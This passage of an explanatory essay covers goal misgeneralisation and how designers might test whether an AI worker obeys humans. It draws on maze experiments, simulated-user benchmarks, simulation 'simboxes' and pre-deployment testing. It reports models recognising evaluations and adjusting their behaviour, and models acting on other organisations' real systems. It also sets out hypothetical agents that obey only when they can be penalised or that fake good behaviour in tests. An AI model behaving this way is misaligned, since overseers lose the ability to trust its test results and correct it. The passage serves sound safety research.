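Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three simple worlds, each a 13-by-13 maze with a mouse. The cheese is usually in the top left corner in the first world and on a dish in the second. In the third, the mouse opens chests with keys. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents mainly on distinguishing levels.

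With standard training, agents pursued the proxy goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the mix in the corner and chest worlds. In the dish world about 1% was enough, even though the researchers had encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's observations to make the dish easier to learn. The share needed therefore differed tenfold across three very similar mazes, and the right share for a building site can't be inferred from any of them. If humans appeared in only 0.1% of training episodes, that would be below the share needed in all three mazes.

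The regret-based methods needed fewer distinguishing levels. One stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and replays them, and another also makes small random changes to the stored levels. In the corner world, every version of these methods produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some versions did so with fewer. The strongest version combined the edited levels with exact regret, which a program calculated by solving each maze. Its agents learned the intended goal in all three worlds at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to one in 100,000.

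Few real tasks allow anyone to calculate regret exactly. A more practical estimate is the highest reward the agent has ever earned in a level minus its recent average. In the chest world, the method that edits levels did worse with this estimate than standard training. Chests were scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent was unlikely to earn a high reward there by luck. The regret estimate for those levels was therefore too low, and the adversary passed over the levels that would have corrected the agent.

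The same problem would probably arise with humans. If the worker has ignored a human in every attempt at an episode, its best reward and recent average there are both zero, so its estimated regret is zero too. The adversary will then treat the episode as impossible rather than as a failure to obey. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a separate network could estimate the highest achievable reward. Designers could train another agent just to serve humans and compare the worker's score with that agent's.

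When replaying levels, the adversary can also only repeat a kind of level that has turned up at least once. When the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, agents learned the intended goal only if the random edits could create some, for example by moving the cheese. No edit to a simulated building site, however, can produce a real person. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can train in any distinguishing level they have identified and can reward the agent correctly there. They accept that other methods may be needed if no level available before deployment distinguishes the goals.

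### Why varied physics doesn't settle the goal

Robotics seems to offer an encouraging precedent. Robot simulators get friction, weights and lighting slightly wrong. One remedy is domain randomisation, which varies these properties between training episodes. A robot that has learned to grip objects of many weights on many surfaces will probably manage a real object, because the real values fall within the range it has practised on. In 2019, OpenAI used an extended version of this method to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube.

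Varying the simulation works for skills because a mistaken assumption about the physical world lowers reward. A robot that relies on one level of friction will drop things when the friction changes, and training will correct it. A proxy goal lowers reward only if the variation creates situations where it and the intended goal call for different actions. Changing the friction on the simulated site will never penalise a worker for having the goal "obey artificial agents", because its planners are still artificial when the friction changes.

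Training on varied levels made the CoinRun agents good at running and jumping through new ones, but did not teach them to seek the coin. Langosco and colleagues list diverse training among the preconditions for goal misgeneralisation. Without it, an agent tends to memorise sequences of moves and fails in a new place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mice still headed for the corner after standard training, which was itself a form of domain randomisation. More variety can therefore make a worker with the wrong goal better at pursuing it.

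### Asking for help when goals disagree

Designers could instead keep all the goals that training leaves possible. Shah and colleagues describe a system that maintains many candidate functions, all of which fit the training data, and defers to a human when those functions would lead to different actions. One way to build it is to train an ensemble, which is a set of networks trained separately on the same task.

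They point out that a system which requires unanimous agreement may be too cautious to be useful. On the building site, "obey whoever holds the planner role" and "obey artificial agents" conflict on every order the manager gives, so the worker would stop and ask each time. If the system takes a weighted vote instead, the result depends heavily on how plausible the designers considered each goal beforehand.

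The members of an ensemble can also all be wrong in the same way. Langosco and colleagues report that their agents learned the same proxy goals across random seeds, so every agent in a CoinRun ensemble might run past the coin. An ensemble can easily miss rare goals too. If one training run in 512 produces a different goal, as happened with Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents, an ensemble of five has only about a 1% chance of including it.

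The closest experiment used one agent's uncertainty, rather than disagreement between several agents, to decide when to ask for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) took a CoinRun agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the end and ran it on levels where the coin was somewhere else. Whenever the agent asked for help, a mentor chose its next move. The mentor was a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins. The researchers ran each version on 1,000 levels.

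At first the agent asked for help when it seemed unsure of its next move. Trinh and colleagues tried five measures of uncertainty, such as whether the probability of the agent's most likely move fell below a threshold. All five helped it collect the coin more often than an agent without a mentor, even when it asked very rarely, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked after reaching the wall at the end of the level and finding no coin there, and rarely when it came across the coin.

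The researchers then trained a separate program to recognise unusual situations, either from the picture on the screen or from the agent's internal representation of it. The internal representation worked better, but asking for help at random moments worked about as well as that, and significantly better than the five measures of uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues suspect this was because the random requests often came early in the level, when the mentor could still lead the agent to the coin.

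To find out how much better the requests for help could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the test levels to decide when to call the mentor. Both collected the coin more often than every other method, and more often than the mentor did by itself. The first program, which was given the screen, called the mentor 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second was given only the original agent's internal representation, and it called the mentor 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It had learned to call near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. They conclude that the original agent probably didn't represent the coin at all, because the coin had never made a difference to what it should do.

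An agent can't be uncertain about something it doesn't represent. A worker trained only among planners might have no internal feature that marks a person as new. It would then ignore the person's orders with full confidence and never ask for help. A pretrained worker should do better, since pretraining has already given it a representation of people.

In the experiment, the mentor's move replaced the agent's, so the agent did not have to accept advice. Designers could build the worker on the building site the same way, so that a request for help handed its controls to the manager. The worker would then not need to have learned to obey her, but this would protect the site only when the worker asked for help.

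### Features that nobody thinks to vary

Every method so far depends on people knowing what to vary, or at least including it in the range of possible levels. Shah and colleagues say that a core difficulty is anticipating all the relevant kinds of variety before an AI system goes into use, and they show that people fail at this even with ordinary pictures. One program for assessing skin lesions was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Another, which checked chest X-rays for pneumonia, gave more positive results for images from hospitals with sicker patients. The developers had collected many images, but those images varied in the wrong ways.

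Some features don't vary in training because nothing has happened yet to change them. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that learned to organise Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she liked to meet friends in restaurants. Its goal might have become "schedule meetings in restaurants" rather than "schedule meetings where Alice prefers". Nobody training the assistant in 2019 would have thought to include a pandemic, and when one came, it might keep booking tables and even mislead Alice about the risk of infection.

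Adding humans to the worker's training would create new constants of this kind. The humans would probably all work for the developer or one of its contractors. They would give orders during their shifts, in a language the developer had chosen, and they would know that they were training an AI system. The worker could learn to obey only people in those circumstances. If every human in training is calm, for instance, the worker will never have encountered an order like one the manager screams as a wall starts to fall.

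Minimax regret does not remove this limit, because its guarantee covers only the levels the adversary can choose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the method to improve as AI systems become more capable, since a more capable adversary should be better at finding or inventing rare situations where the agent fails. This seems likely for situations a simulator can represent. But an adversary that can change only wall layouts will not invent an unfamiliar kind of instruction-giver, however capable it is.

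### The price of human time

Ngo gave no figures for how much human time training would need, but a rough calculation shows how quickly it grows. The table gives the working time needed for different shares of human episodes, assuming that each human episode takes five minutes of one person's time and that a full-time employee works 2,000 hours a year.

| Share of episodes with a human | 10 million episodes in all | 1 billion episodes in all |
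|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 months | 42 years |
| 1% | 4 years | 420 years |
| 10% | 42 years | 4,200 years |

A large AI company could afford 42 years of working time (42 people for one year), but hardly any could justify 4,200. The cost therefore depends as much on how many episodes the worker needs as on the share of them that involve humans, and a pretrained worker may need far fewer episodes than one trained from scratch. Someone also has to judge whether the worker did what the human wanted, which is harder to automate than checking whether a building matches its plan.

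The regret-based methods replay the same difficult level until the agent handles it correctly. This takes almost no effort in a maze, but a person would have to repeat her part each time. A recording could replace her only in tasks where she never has to respond to the agent.

Simulators fitted to human data are the obvious substitute for contact with humans. Training with Suh and colleagues' simulator improved an assistant's work with real people, even though every partner in that training was artificial. For obedience, such a simulator is most useful against rules that depend on how the instruction-giver behaves. If it hesitates and changes its mind as people do, a worker that obeys only brisk, consistent planners will lose reward. But if the worker can recognise the simulator as an AI system, the rule "obey artificial agents" still earns full reward. In the earlier inequality, $a$ is then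 zero for that rule, however many simulated users the worker trains with. The recordings behind a simulator may also contain few of the instructions that matter most, such as an order to stop a crane, because people rarely need to give those to a chatbot.

Designers with a small budget could have an adversary run cheap simulated users through many situations to find those in which the worker disregards its instruction-giver, then repeat the worst of them with real people. They should also choose episodes where obeying a human and obeying an AI lead to very different results, such as one in which the manager orders the worker to stop and the scheduling program tells it to continue. A worker that obeys the program could then lose its entire reward, which would raise $d$ to 1. In the example where a worker lost only 0.1 by ignoring a human, raising $d$ to 1 would reduce the share of human episodes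 needed from over 10% to just over 1%.

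## What tests can show before deployment

Designers will want to test the agent before it controls a crane, however they divide its training between people and simulated users. Ngo's proposed default test is to put the agent in simulated worlds that are new to it, with AIs it has never met, and see what happens. If the AIs cooperate, and especially if some of them obey the others' commands, he would count that as evidence that they are safe. The evidence would be particularly valuable if the AIs had trained in very different ways. Designers could then deploy the agent on increasingly complex real tasks.

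Ngo also argued that such tests are meaningful only if the agent can misbehave deliberately. To do that, it must be able to predict the consequences of its actions and have a theory of mind, which is the ability to model what others know and want. Many safety tests contain objects whose labels make sense only to the researchers. If an agent in a small grid world pushes a block onto a square labelled "off switch", the researchers may record that it disabled its off switch, but as far as the agent is concerned it has only moved a block. Ngo expected sufficiently advanced language models to understand enough to misbehave deliberately, though he thought misbehaviour would be easiest to observe in three-dimensional worlds.

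He also suggested a theoretical approach. Biologists can work out when animals will help or harm each other from how closely related they are, and a similar analysis of agents' incentives might yield testable predictions about whether agents will compete or cooperate. This analysis would not show whom the worker will obey, because the rival rules gave the worker identical incentives in training.

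### Fifty unfamiliar AIs

Suppose the designers run Ngo's default test with 50 AI systems from other companies. Each gives orders in its own style, and the worker obeys them all. This rules out several rules the worker might have learned, such as obeying only messages in the trained format. But a worker that obeys all instruction-givers and one that obeys only artificial ones were both certain to pass. By Bayes' theorem,

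$$\frac{P(\text{obeys all} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{obeys only AIs} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{obeys all})}{P(\text{obeys only AIs})}.$$

Suppose the designers initially gave a 50% chance to the rule about format, 25% to "obey artificial agents" and 25% to "obey instruction-givers". The test rules out the first, leaving the other two at 50% each. It was worth running, because the chance that the worker will obey a human manager who speaks in her own words has doubled. Testing with another 5,000 AIs would leave that chance at 50%, but testing with a single human in the same world could show which of the two remaining rules the worker learned.

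Obeying unfamiliar AIs is also probably unsafe. A worker that obeys any AI it meets would obey one that a thief had connected to the site. AIs that cooperate readily with each other might cooperate against people. The designers would learn more by testing how the worker responds to conflicting orders from a human and an AI.

### Sealed worlds and a final choice

In 2022 Jacob Cannell proposed a more ambitious programme of simulated tests in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*. He wanted altruistic rather than obedient agents, which would learn what others value and act on it, or at least increase others' power to get what they want. To find designs that produce such agents, he would raise small societies of candidate agents in sealed simulations called "simboxes". These might range in complexity from a text adventure run by a language model to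 a fantasy world with magic instead of technology.

The agents would normally be born and die in the simulation. Panels of people would watch how the agents treated one another and score their altruism. They could also inspect the agents' thoughts. The agents would never receive the scores, so they could not learn to please the judges. In the most advanced tests, one agent would gain enough power to save or destroy its world. The researchers could then copy the other inhabitants out of several such worlds and ask which world they would like to return to.

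This final choice could expose an agent that behaves well only because somebody can penalise it. Such an agent has no reason to behave well once it has more power than everybody else in its world, whereas an altruistic agent still has one.

The test works only if the agent believes its power is real, so Cannell would keep the inhabitants ignorant of modern technology and even of the concepts of computation and simulation. He worried less about agents hacking their way out than about religion. An agent that expects a god to judge it after death has a selfish reason to be kind, and observers could not easily tell such kindness from altruism. Cannell would prefer inhabitants without such beliefs or, failing that, ones who believe in a god that judges by arbitrary rules unrelated to altruism.

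In an online discussion of the proposal, one participant was fairly confident that toy worlds could be rich enough to train human-level AGI, but saw a trade-off between making a world realistic enough to judge alignment and keeping the AGI from breaking out. Another argument was that the simulations need not reproduce every possible threat, because a general solution to alignment would deal with them all.

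That argument holds only if the solution would extend to humans. The inhabitants of a simbox are artificial, so an agent that saves them has shown altruism only towards artificial agents, and Ngo's doubt applies to it as much as to the worker. Cannell partly answers this doubt. He expects AGI to resemble the human brain and to grow up in human culture, or a simulated version of it, and he wants agents to learn to recognise and empower other agents in general, including humans. If he is right, humans may seem less foreign to the agents than they would to Ngo's worker. But the final choice would test this only if some of those whose fate the agent decided were human, or at least behaved like humans in the ways the agent responds to.

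Simboxes also mainly test designs. If the successful agents stay inside, developers will deploy a new agent of the same design with a different upbringing. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, changing only the random seed could change which object an agent preferred. Cannell would let a few especially promising agents leave, but they would then learn that their whole lives had been a test.

Today's language models don't meet Cannell's conditions. He wanted to keep the internet's knowledge away from untested agents, but developers now begin by training models on a large part of it.

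### How well simulated users stand in for people

Developers usually test language models with simulated users instead of real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the two resemble each other on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from customers of an airline and a shop. For each of 165 tasks, three people played the customer described in the instructions, with 451 participants in all. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

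The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, completing up to 77.8%. These simulators tended to give all the relevant details at once, stay polite and cooperate when the agent made mistakes, which made its job easier.

To compare behaviour, Zhou and colleagues measured how often people and simulators did various things, such as sending a short message. If the rate is $H$ for people and $M$ for a simulator, the simulator's score on that item is

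$$\frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100.$$

For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with only 1% of GPT-4o's, which gives GPT-4o a score of about 7 out of 100. An overall index combines four groups of such scores with two other measures. One is how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its success rates with people, and the other is how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while human participants scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with one another.

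Using a more capable model didn't reliably help, except within OpenAI's GPT series. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to behave more as people had, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Four of the simulators were models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate users or human behaviour, and they scored only 46.9 to 67.2. A difference in tasks may explain why Suh and colleagues, by contrast, found that a simulator fitted to human messages made a better training partner. Their users were asking for help with writing, while a τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions throughout a conversation, which Zhou and colleagues think the fine-tuned models did poorly. One of them sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent. A simulator that is good for training in one setting can therefore be unsuitable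 for testing in another.

How users react when things go wrong matters most in a test of obedience. People were more likely to object or accuse the agent, whereas many simulators just tried another approach. As a simulator, GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. These figures are approximate because a program identified the changes by matching words and counted them throughout the conversation, not just after mistakes. Still, a user who politely tries something else is unlikely to tell an agent to stop or undo its work, which is the kind of order Ngo most wanted agents to obey.

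An automatic score can also miss disobedience. τ-bench checks whether the company's database ends up in the expected state. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that this check failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. A similar check on the building site would pass a worker whose wall matched the plan, even if the manager had told the worker to stop halfway through. A language model's judgments can also differ from people's. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did, but was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded.

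Zhou and colleagues still suggest using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the main conclusions hold. If several simulators agree, the result is less likely to depend on one model's peculiarities, but the simulators may all differ from people in the same way. The human participants were also playing a role, with no real ticket or refund at stake, so real customers might be even less patient. The participants came from one mostly English-speaking population in the United States.

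### Models that recognise a test

An agent that can model other minds well enough to meet Ngo's condition may also be able to model the people testing it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is already a practical problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that GPT-5 sometimes noted in its reasoning that it was being tested and adjusted its behaviour to suit the type of test. In the experiment on honesty with human and AI overseers, newer models recognised the test too often to give a usable result.

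Neither observation shows that a model was hiding disobedience, but awareness of being tested could make a pass weaker evidence of obedience. Suppose a worker disobeys people whenever it thinks a situation is real and obeys them whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises each test with probability $r$, independently of the others, it passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $r^n$. With $r = 0.9$, it passes all 20 of 20 tests about 12% of the time. If designers initially think they are equally likely to have this worker or an obedient one that always passes, 20 passes should lower their suspicion from 50% to about 11%. With $r = 0.99$, the worker passes all 20 about 82% of the time, and their suspicion should fall only to about 45%. Recognition is unlikely to be independent across real tests, which often share a format or an unnatural style, so a worker that recognises one will probably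 recognise others.

Some AI researchers hope to use this uncertainty by training an AI in a series of ever larger simulations, so that when it reached the real world it would suspect another simulation and continue to behave. If Anyone Builds It's *What if we make it think it’s in a simulation?* argues that a very capable AI would not be fooled, because the real world is far more detailed than a simulation, contains a plausible explanation of how the AI came to exist, and has far more computing power than it takes to run the AI. The real world also responds in ways that are hard to fake. For example, if the AI made a brilliant trade on the stock market, a billion trades by other intelligent participants might follow within a day.

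This argument doesn't refute Cannell, whose agents would lack the knowledge to use most of these clues. For example, a villager who has never heard of a computer can't ask whether her world contains enough computers to run her mind. But once his agents left the simulation and learned how the real world works, they could use the clues to realise that their circumstances had changed, even if they hadn't recognised the test while it was going on. An agent that had learned to obey only in the simulated world might then stop obeying.

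A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that models under test had acted on other organisations' real systems. Such behaviour is hard to interpret without knowing what the model believed. If it thought the systems were part of the exercise, it may have been mistaken about the facts, but if it knew they were real, it disregarded a limit. Similarly, if the worker on the building site ignored the manager because it took her for a simulated user, the designers might wrongly conclude that it had no inclination to obey people.

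### Situations too dangerous to test

Some situations are too dangerous to stage as tests. In his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can let an AI fail in a safe situation, correct it and try again. But when an AI has a real chance to take control away from people, developers are relying on it to refuse. They can't test directly whether it will refuse without risking the loss of control, and if that happens they can't start again.

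On the building site, the manager can safely test the worker by ordering it to stop an empty crane, because she can cut the power if it disobeys. If the worker later ran the whole site, including the power supply, she could no longer make it stop. A worker that obeys whoever can penalise it would comply in the first situation but have no reason to in the second. The empty-crane test therefore can't show how this worker would behave once the manager could no longer penalise it. Cannell's final choice is meant to make the second situation safe to test, but it depends on the agent not realising that it is in a simulation.

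Carlsmith does not think the problem is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him, even though the friend has never had the opportunity, and engineers landed people on the moon without being able to practise a real landing first. An AI also needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every one imaginable. Researchers can study an AI's behaviour much more thoroughly than a person's. They can run the AI through an enormous number of safe situations at computer speed, change one detail at a time to find out what triggers bad behaviour, and repeat the tests after each change to its training.

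Designers can also look for safe situations that resemble the step to a dangerous one. For example, they could gradually give the worker control of more of the site's power, while keeping a separate switch that it didn't know about. If it became slower to obey as its control increased, that would be a warning, even though it never had a real chance of taking over.

This approach would fail if the worker suspected a hidden switch and behaved well for that reason. Carlsmith therefore treats it as a separate task to stop an AI from distorting the evidence by faking good behaviour. He sees various ways to attempt this but thinks they could easily fail. He also expects safe tests to become scarcer as systems become more capable, because a system good enough at manipulation might be dangerous even to talk to.

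### Starting with small jobs

The last part of Ngo's proposal, real tasks of increasing difficulty, puts the worker among real people while its mistakes can do little harm, for example when it controls only a wheelbarrow. This is well suited to catching the failure he named, because a worker that has learned to obey only artificial agents, and doesn't hide it, will ignore the manager from the start. Staged use also doesn't depend on a simulated manager behaving like a real one. The real manager may speak from across the site, change her mind or give an order that makes no sense until she explains it, and testers don't have to think of these variations beforehand.

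A good record gives much weaker evidence about rare orders than about common ones. Suppose the worker obeys the manager's first 3,000 orders. If it disobeyed a share $p$ of orders at random, the chance of seeing no disobedience in $n$ orders would be $(1-p)^n$. For 3,000 orders, this chance falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.1%, so a higher overall rate of disobedience is unlikely. But if only six of the orders were to stop in the middle of a job, the worker could disobey as many as 39% of such orders and still have about a 5% chance of obeying all six. The manager can hold drills to collect more examples, though the worker may learn to recognise them.

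The record also covers only the people on the site and what the worker could do at that stage. A crew that has worked with it for months may give clearer orders than the next crew. As the worker takes on larger jobs, it may also have more to gain by disobeying, so its conduct with the wheelbarrow is weaker evidence of what it would do with the power supply. Carlsmith regards each move into a new kind of dangerous situation as another attempt that has to succeed the first time, although he thinks success in the first such situation would be meaningful evidence for the method that produced it. The manager can put off the most dangerous of these moves by keeping a power switch that the worker can't reach, but as long as she has the switch, she can't be sure the worker would obey her without it.
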